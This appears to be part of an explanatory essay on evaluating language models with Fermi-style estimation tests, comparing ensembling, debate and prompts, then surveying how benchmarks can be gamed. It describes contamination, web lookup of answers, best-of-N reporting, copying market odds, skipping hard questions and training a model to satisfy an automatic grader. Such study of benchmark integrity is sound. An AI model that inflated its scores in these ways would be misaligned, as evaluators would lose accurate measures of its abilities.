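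Even that small gain probably didn't come from the discussion. In a second experiment, some copies revised while seeing only their own previous answer, and they improved by 0.029 orders of magnitude, against 0.021 for copies that saw their teammates' answers. The prompt told the teams that consensus was not the goal and that they should change an answer only to fix a concrete mistake, but they converged anyway. (A software fault showed some copies a wrong version of a teammate's number. Leaving out the affected teams made no difference to these results.)

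Mixing different models helped more. A team drawn from five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than the average for teams made of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures beat a team of copies of the best model, gpt-oss-20b, by more than chance could explain.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports a better result from debate. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were shown 14 photographs of a jar and asked how many plastic disks it held. The average squared log error was 0.230 for a single answer, 0.195 for the average of three and 0.164 when the three models agreed on a number after discussion. The typical error thus fell from a factor of 3.0 for a single answer to a factor of 2.5 after discussion. Discussion among three copies of one model did not reduce the error, which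 matches the finding on REALFP. The Google model alone was more accurate than the mixed group, so the gain may have come from the other two models moving towards its estimate.

Changing the prompt affected REALFP scores more than adding answers did. Six models were tested with both a short prompt and a longer one that included instructions to break the quantity into factors and keep track of the powers of ten. The longer prompt reduced their average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude, or 8 percent.

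Fortuna and Bertalanič also gave each of the five members of a mixed team a different method, such as comparing with a known quantity, setting upper and lower bounds, or working backwards from the units. This reduced the team's error by 4.6 percent and A by 10 percent. The reduction in team error is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts they tried. If it is real, it is what we would expect when a model has usable knowledge that it leaves out of its usual decomposition.

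### Large gains from taking the median

Chuang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about repeated answers. Taking the median of 30 answers to each of their marble-counting questions produced large improvements, especially in weaker models. Fortuna and Bertalanič later put the same 15 questions to 14 models, two of which appear under the same names in both studies. The first three columns of numbers below are normalized errors from Chuang and colleagues. The last column is the reduction in capped log error in the rerun when 30 answers replace one, calculated from the published shares.

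| Model | One answer, no randomness | Mean of 30 | Median of 30 | Reduction in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 10,005 | 26.6 | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 | 4.80 | 0.81 | about 7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 1.00 | not tested |

In the first study, Llama 3.1 8B's median answer had 71 percent less error than its single answer. In the rerun, the median model improved by 2.1 percent.

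The gap is just as wide for the two models that both studies tested, so the models' age can't be the main reason for it. The way the answers were combined can't be the main reason either. The rerun used the geometric mean, and switching to the median lowered the typical gain to 1.1 percent, although it raised the largest gain from 21.7 to 35.5 percent.

The studies also compare the combined answer with different baselines. Chuang and colleagues used one answer generated with randomness switched off, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič used the average error of the randomly varying answers. This difference cannot explain the larger gain Chuang and colleagues found, because using the average error would make their gain larger still. The average error of 30 answers cannot be smaller than the error of their mean, because errors on opposite sides cancel in the mean. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average error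 in their study was therefore at least 4.80, and measured against that, the gain from taking the median would be at least 83 percent instead of 71.

The error measure explains much more. Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers for the number of marbles in a measuring cup, ranging from 0 to 73,384, with a median of 81. The true count is 62. Suppose a model's single answer to this question is 73,384, and on the other 14 questions both its single answer and its median are three times the true value. Replacing the 73,384 with the median of 81 would reduce the average normalized error by 98 percent, from 80.7 to 1.9, but the average log error by only 30 percent, from 0.65 to 0.45.

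A drop of 30 percent is still far more than 2 percent, so something else must differ. This could be temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Chuang and colleagues used 1.0, while Fortuna and Bertalanič mostly used 0.4. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it to 1.0 for four models on REALFP, the spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by only about 1 percent. They didn't repeat this on the marble questions, where the result could be different.

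The order of the response is a more likely explanation. Chuang and colleagues had models reason before answering, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič required the number before any explanation. In the rerun, Llama 3.1 8B overestimated the marble questions by a factor of about 60 on average, which would mean a normalized error near 60 or higher. The median of its answers in the first study had an error of 0.81. Taking the median can't account for that difference, because if all thirty answers were about 60 times too high, their median would be too. Most of the model's individual answers in the first study must have been much better. Reasoning first also lets each attempt use different inputs, so there is more variation for the median to remove. Neither study tested this explanation by changing only the order.

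Results from newer models fall between the two. Brenne and Meske asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five REALFP questions 30 times each and let them reason before answering. Averaging the answers reduced the mean percentage error by 9 to 13 percent. For the number of blood units donated per day, GPT-5's error fell from 20.1 to 9.4 percent, because its answers fell on both sides of the key. For the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, its error fell only from 135 to 126 percent, because most of its answers were too high. Five questions are a small sample, and because they are published, the models may have seen the keys.

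Averaging therefore helps when attempts vary around the truth or when some are absurd. This benefit doesn't show whether the attempts involve reasoning, because a program that picked random numbers around a remembered figure would benefit too.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

An experiment that could separate these explanations would vary three things at once: whether the prompt supplies the inputs, whether the quantity is old or new, and whether the question alters a fact. It would use clear questions with measured or official answers, so that bad keys could not explain the shared errors. The explanations make different predictions:

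| How the model answers | Old and new quantities | Inputs supplied | One fact altered tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer | Much better on old | Little change on old | Estimate stays put |
| Guesses a typical size | About the same | Little change | Estimate moves too little |
| Combines poor inputs correctly | About the same | Shared error mostly disappears | Estimate moves tenfold |
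| Uses a wrong decomposition | About the same | Shared error remains | Estimate may move by the wrong amount |

Fortuna and Bertalanič gave models a general list of constants, such as the world's population and the density of steel, in the version of the task where a calculator did the multiplication. The error went up, which suggests that the inputs may have to be specific to the question. They say they have not tested question-specific facts or longer reasoning.

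Each old quantity should be paired with a new one that needs the same decomposition and has an answer of similar size. Otherwise a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for recall. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found that the advantage of large commercial models over small ones on yes-or-no questions from a prediction market was 35.8 percent overall but only 8.9 percent on questions settled after every model's training cutoff. The two sets of questions were not matched, so recall may explain only part of the drop.

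This comparison needs many questions. The uncertainties reported by Fortuna and Bertalanič imply that a model's capped error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 orders of magnitude across questions. With 100 old and 100 new questions, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.23 orders of magnitude, unless the pairing reduced it. Asking each question more often would hardly help, because repeated answers share most of their error. A tester with a fixed budget should write more questions and ask each one only a few times.

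Testing with altered facts takes far fewer questions. If a prompt says that one Chicago family in fifty owns a piano, instead of one in five, the number of tuners should fall by a factor of ten. The tester compares a model's answers to the two versions, so an error that affects both equally, such as a wrong population, cancels out. A mistake in the answer key doesn't matter either, because the tester only needs to know how much the answer should change. The food study made a similar comparison by varying the weight.

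A model that has memorized NASA's figure of 150 tuners could pass this test without estimating anything, by dividing the figure by ten to get 15. The altered questions therefore also have to include new quantities, for which the model has no published answer to rescale.

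## How estimation tests can be gamed, compared with other designs

A model can do well on an estimation test without estimating by rescaling a memorized answer. Scores can also be inflated in ways that don't involve training, such as looking the answer up or publishing only the best of several results. Constant guesses and hedged ranges exploit the scoring formula, but a baseline and a proper scoring rule expose them. Some kinds of preparation that look like cheating also make a model better at estimating. A real improvement should carry over to new quantities that nobody prepared the model for.

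### Training on released questions

The answers to REALFP, MARBLES and some Science Olympiad exams are public, so any developer can train a model on them, either deliberately or by failing to filter them out. Even a hobbyist could train a published model on all of REALFP.

Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and matches in meaning. The search did not cover the reference answers, which is reasonable for coding and maths tasks. To rule out contamination of an estimation test, a developer would also have to search for the answers, because they can appear in the data without the questions.

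Outsiders can't search a model's training data, so they often write variants of the test questions and check whether the score falls. *Test of Time* (2025) cites several studies that found such drops. But the score may also fall because the variants are harder than the original questions.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, using human results to correct for the difference in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percent higher on the 2024 problems than the human results predicted, and one scored about 40 percent higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest. Science Olympiad's estimation event would allow the same comparison if the organizers released the teams' scores along with the questions.

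Score gains on memorized questions do not reflect better estimation, but a model trained on worked solutions may also learn inputs and decompositions that help it with other questions.

### Drilling inputs and decompositions

Human contestants drill too. Science Olympiad's guide for teachers advises contestants to remember that a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, and says that a problem that takes several minutes at first may take a fraction of a minute with practice. Contestants can use constants they have memorized, but the guide says they can't bring calculators, crib sheets or lists of constants.

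Whoever writes the prompt can similarly give a model a table of inputs, but a tester who reads the whole prompt will notice it. A table that a developer puts in the training data is much harder to detect. It is also hard to object to, since knowing the population of Chicago is part of estimating how many piano tuners work there.

An experiment with people shows that drilling some inputs can improve estimates of others. In *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation*, subjects estimated the populations of 99 countries, studied the true figures for 24 of them, and then estimated all 99 again. Their estimates for the other 75 countries became 48 percent more accurate, but they were hardly any better at ranking those countries by population. They had learned from the 24 figures how populous countries tend to be, but not which of the others were larger.

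A model could improve in the same limited way. If all its estimates are ten times too high, its average fp_score is 0.67. Dividing every estimate by ten would raise the score to 1 without making the model any better at ranking the quantities by size. This correction is a real but small improvement, and it requires only a single number. Testers can detect it by reporting the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values alongside the average error.

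The choice of facts also matters. In a second experiment, one group studied populations that confirmed their belief that European countries are large and Asian countries small, and their rankings got worse. Another group studied populations that contradicted the belief, and their rankings improved.

Decompositions are easy to drill because a few of them cover many questions. SYNTHFP is a ready-made practice set. There is little direct evidence on whether such practice would help with unfamiliar Fermi problems, but researchers have studied practice on generated puzzles:

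- *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a small model on algorithmic tasks only. Its performance rose by 29.1 percent in algebra and 22.3 percent in geometry, although it had practised neither.
- *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles. The share of hard olympiad problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 23 percent.
- *Reasoning Core* (2026) found that the tasks a small model had fully mastered did not transfer better than others. The most useful ones were those it had partly learned. One possible reason is that a model can master a task by learning a narrow set of outputs.

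Drilling can therefore build a general skill, but a perfect score on the drilled task is not evidence that it has. *GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether AI agents learn from experience on business tasks, offers a way to check. Each group of tasks has five training tasks, which teach separate rules, and five test tasks, which combine those rules in new ways. If the training tasks simply demonstrated the test procedure, an agent might improve just by reusing a template.

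The same design would work for estimation. Suppose a developer has drilled a model on estimating the number of beans in a jar and the number of piano tuners in a city. A tester could ask how many people it would take to count the beans in a full grain silo in one day. The model would have to combine the volume calculation from the jar problem with the workload calculation from the tuner problem, without being told that it needs both.

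### Looking answers up

A model with web access may look up an answer without anyone intending it to. Whether this is cheating depends on the test's rules. For example, Science Olympiad's North Carolina organizers allowed internet searches in 2021.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens on medical exams. They looked for three kinds of leak and used a different method to detect each:

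- The search returns the address of a site that hosts test questions. A program matches the address against a list of known patterns.
- The agent opens a page that contains the question but not the answer. A program finds the longest run of text that the page shares with the question.
- The agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer. A second language model reads the page and judges whether it gives the answer away. On one exam where people had also labeled the pages, this model found 83 percent of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

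On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95 percent of those right. It got 84.4 percent of the questions right where it had only come across a suspicious address. Excluding the questions with leaked answers would lower its overall score by about 2.5 points.

The effect is small because the agent would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway. Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4 percent across the exams.

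Looking up answers could raise an estimation score by more, because even a good estimate rarely earns full marks. If the model in Sentinel's rerun of REALFP had found the reference answers to a typical quarter of the questions, its average fp_score would have risen from 0.61 to about 0.70. The leaks would also be harder to detect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table gives a figure for piano tuners in Chicago, but it isn't on a site that hosts tests and doesn't contain the question, so only the method that checks for the answer itself could detect the leak.

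A score that comes from looking up the answer is not evidence that a model can estimate. Finding an official figure is still a skill, and it is more useful than estimating when the figure exists. Looking up only the inputs is less of a problem, because the model still has to decide how to break the problem down. Wang and colleagues recommend cutting agents off from the web during tests, publishing their search records, and using private or freshly generated questions. A tester who wants to allow searches in an estimation test can ask for quantities that nobody has published.

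### Choosing what to report

A developer can also test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a public voting platform before one release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this strategy and found that picking the best of 20 versions adds about 50 points to a score of around 1,200. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of head-to-head votes.

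Small estimation tests are especially vulnerable. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best score will be about two standard errors above the average. On Sentinel's 29 questions, where the standard error is about 0.07, that adds 0.14 to the fp_score. On the 529 usable REALFP questions, it adds only 0.03.

In practice the versions would make many of the same errors, which reduces the gain. If their scores have a correlation of r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.83, close to the correlation Fortuna and Bertalanič found between different models' errors, the gain falls from 0.14 to 0.06.

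The relevant correlation is the one between published scores, which can differ greatly from agreement on individual questions. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on two exams, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. The typical correlation between versions was about 0.9 when all the questions were pooled, but only 0.46 when each exam counted for half of the score, because the smaller exam then contributed 91 percent of the random variation. An estimation benchmark that gave 15 jar questions the same weight as 500 others would have the same weakness.

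Outsiders can't see how many versions a developer tried, but they can check whether a lead is large enough to show that one model is better than another. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show this, even assuming that nobody had selected the best of several versions. The surest check is to retest the winner on new questions. If the versions differed in skill, part of its lead will remain.

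Testers can also skew results by choosing which questions and models to include. Sentinel's model averaged 0.61 on REALFP overall but 0.67 on questions with answers between 1 and a million, so reporting only those questions would have made it look better. Dropping "ambiguous" questions after seeing the results has a similar effect. The choice of models also matters in comparisons with people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best forecasting bots trailed professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

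To limit these choices, testers can fix the questions, prompts, scoring rule and number of attempts in advance. They also need a rule for missing answers, or a model can raise its average score by refusing hard questions. On an estimation test, they could replace each missing answer with the constant baseline's estimate.

### Exams and new competitions

Fixed-answer exams give every model the same questions and compare the answers with a key. They are easy to grade, but a model that has trained on the key or finds it online can answer correctly without working out the answers. Keeping the questions private helps, but Balunovic and colleagues point out that outsiders then can't verify the results, and that the owners may give only some companies access. Writing hard questions is also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from experts in many fields, needed a $500,000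 prize pool.

MathArena avoids most of this expense by using problems written for mathematics competitions. The researchers test models within hours or days of a competition publishing its problems, before a developer could realistically train on them. They tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, for about $2,000 in fees. A program grades numerical answers, with some manual checks, and two human judges grade proofs.

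A new competition can still contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 30 AIME 2025 problems and found similar versions of 8. Most were easy and didn't affect the overall results. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also warns that recent publication alone doesn't make a test set clean. Developers can also train models on standard contest techniques, which human contestants practice too, but this mostly builds real skill. The bigger problem is that models were already solving nearly all but the hardest numerical problems in 2025.

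### Problems from a generator

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to generate the problems for its 44 tasks. The 29 easy tasks include sorting and arithmetic, the 5 medium ones involve continuing number sequences, and the 10 hard ones include sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. The medium and hard tasks come in 117 variations. A program also finds every valid solution to each problem, so the answer key is not in doubt.

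Srivastava and colleagues argue that contamination is negligible because each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, far more than any training set could contain. But they get this figure by multiplying the settings by the number of random seeds (the starting numbers for the generator), and different seeds can produce the same problem. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and three pegs has 3⁸ = 6,561 legal positions, so there are only about 43 million combinations of start and finish. The researchers also used the same seed, 42, in all their experiments, and the generator is public, so anyone who runs it with that seed and the same settings should get the same problems. A tester can fix this by choosing a secret seed.

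Even if a test's seed is secret, a developer can generate millions of sudokus and train a model until it solves new ones reliably. The model will then be good at sudoku, but its score will no longer show how it handles an unfamiliar problem. A model that can run code can also write a program to solve the puzzle. The published version of *BeyondBench* reports that without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.8 percent for GPT-5 and by 44 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

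Musawi and Lu's cipher test is a simpler generator, in which the model encodes or decodes text by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They used shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12, with both English words and nonsense words. Their results from December 2024 show an advantage from contamination, which they had wanted the test to prevent. With English words and an open-ended prompt, GPT-4o got 82 percent right at a shift of 3, the most common one online, but 40 percent at 6 and 34 percent at 9. With nonsense words it got 16 to 20 percent at all three shifts.

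Musawi and Lu conclude that the model had memorized how some English words look when shifted by three letters. Varying the shift revealed this, much as changing an input to an estimation question would reveal a memorized answer. But the alphabet allows only 25 shifts, so a developer could quickly train a model on all of them.

### Forecasts that copy a market

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) asks for the probabilities of future events, so the outcomes can't leak. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks and gives AI teams 24 hours to respond, which leaves little time for people to answer them by hand. Half of the questions are about combinations of two events. Teams have to answer every question, so they can't pick the easy ones.

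Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. If a model skips one of these, Karger and colleagues fill in the crowd's forecast. They admit this may seem generous, but otherwise teams that copied the price from the website would have an advantage. Copying works very well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it by more than chance could explain.

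Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) found a similar result in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. They had four models with web access predict all 104 matches, each about a day in advance. The models' probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the betting odds, and all four models picked the same result in 92 percent of matches. None had a better Brier score than the odds.

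The models' explanations aren't enough to tell whether they copied the betting odds. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12 percent of its forecasts but still ended up close to them. It could have used them without saying so, or reached similar conclusions from the same football news. Blocking betting sites for half of the matches would help distinguish between these possibilities. Finding and trusting good odds is sensible forecasting, but it takes little reasoning about football.

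Developers can also have models practice forecasting. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a practice environment built from 1,568 settled market events and 18.8 million dated news articles. In it, a model can research an old event as if it were still in the future. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) turns daily news into training questions. This practice is legitimate, and any improvement it brings in forecasts of events that haven't happened yet is real.

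The comparison with humans can also make the models look better than they are. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with people with outstanding forecasting records. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment is a forecasting company with an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

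### Unsolved questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with no known answer. The researchers started with about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept those that were at least two years old and had plenty of views and votes. Language models and then human reviewers cut these down to 500, most of them about science and mathematics.

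Because UQ's questions are unsolved, it has no answer key to leak, although Nie and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may have solved a question elsewhere. With no key to grade against, UQ has language models check each answer first, and people then review the ones that pass. On the leaderboard in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, OpenAI's o3 Pro passed the automatic check on 75 questions, but people had confirmed only 4 of its answers. GPT-5 passed on 88, with none confirmed. Reviewers may not have reached all of the others, so these figures don't give an error rate. Still, a developer who trained a model to satisfy the automatic check could raise its pass rate without solving anything, and only the human review would reveal this.

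### The designs compared

| Design | What can leak | What can be drilled | How sure the answer is | How long a question lasts | Cost | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of new quantities | Inputs, and related figures | Inputs and common decompositions | Exact for counts, rough for many others | Until someone publishes the answer | About an hour for a set of jars | Knowledge of the world, decomposition, rough arithmetic |
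| Fixed-answer exams | Questions and answers | The subject matter | High, apart from faulty keys | Until the questions leak | High for expert questions | Subject knowledge and problem solving |
| Generated problems | The generator and its seed | Every type of task | Certain | One use, but new ones are free | Almost nothing per problem | Following procedures and searching for solutions |
| New competitions | Similar older problems | Contest techniques | High | Days to months | Low, except for grading proofs | Mathematical problem solving |
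| Yes-or-no forecasts | Market prices | Past events | Certain once settled | Until the outcome is known | Low, but results take time | Weighing evidence about the future |
| Unsolved questions | Solutions posted elsewhere | Satisfying the automatic check | Unknown until experts agree | Until someone solves it | Expert time for each answer | Research and problem solving |

Estimation tests can resist leaks because a tester can create a quantity that has never been written down. But they give credit for near misses, so remembering the figure for a similar quantity helps far more than it would in an exam that accepts only the exact number. A model also has no market price to copy when it estimates an obscure quantity, although it may be able to copy last year's figure instead.

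Training a model on practice questions undermines estimation tests less than it undermines tests made of generated puzzles. A model that has learned thousands of real quantities can use them on questions that no developer anticipated, whereas practice at sudoku may mostly help with sudoku. The main weakness of estimation tests is that a model can learn the few common ways to break a question into parts, so a test needs questions that combine them in unusual ways.

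Estimation questions have less certain answers than other test designs. Science Olympiad's guide, for example, estimates the number of fish in the oceans. It assumes that most fish live in the top 10 metres and are 20 metres apart, gives each fish 1,000 cubic metres of water, and arrives at 3 × 10¹² fish. But a cube with 20-metre sides holds 8,000 cubic metres, which would give about 4 × 10¹¹ fish and a different exponent. The guide notes that other assumptions would lead to other answers. Generated puzzles don't have this problem, and estimation tests can avoid it by asking only for things that somebody has counted or measured. The guide's estimate of American rice consumption, 6 billion pounds a year, is easy to trust because official data gave 5.2 billion.

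A question about how many beans are in a jar stays usable until its answer is published, and the tester can then fill a different jar. Such questions last longer than competition problems, but a program that generates problems can produce new ones faster than a tester can count the beans in a new jar.

The time needed to prepare a test depends on how precise the result has to be. A test with a few jars takes about an hour to prepare, while the Science Olympiad guide's author spends 30 to 60 hours writing one exam. If fp_scores vary between questions as much as they did on REALFP, a standard error of 0.02 requires about 380 questions. Counting objects for that many questions would be tedious. Computing the answers from a private dataset would be quicker, but the tester would need to have one.

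The strongest argument for estimation is that it tests whether a model can use knowledge of the world. Someone who knows only the alphabet can solve a cipher, and a sudoku requires even less knowledge. Neither would reveal that a model confuses cement with concrete. Yes-or-no forecasts do require knowledge of the world, but they record less of it than numerical estimates do. For example, one ForecastBench question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent. A model that predicts a rise of 11 percent and one that predicts 500 percent would both answer yes, while a numerical estimate would separate them. The institute that runs ForecastBench planned to add quantile questions, whose answers are points on a probability distribution, in the fall of 2026.

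The same breadth makes a low estimation score harder to interpret. A model that fails a sudoku has made a mistake in following the rules, but a model that gets an estimate about the Grand Canyon wrong may have recalled a bad input, chosen the wrong decomposition or made an arithmetic error. The tester has to supply the inputs or read the working to find out which.
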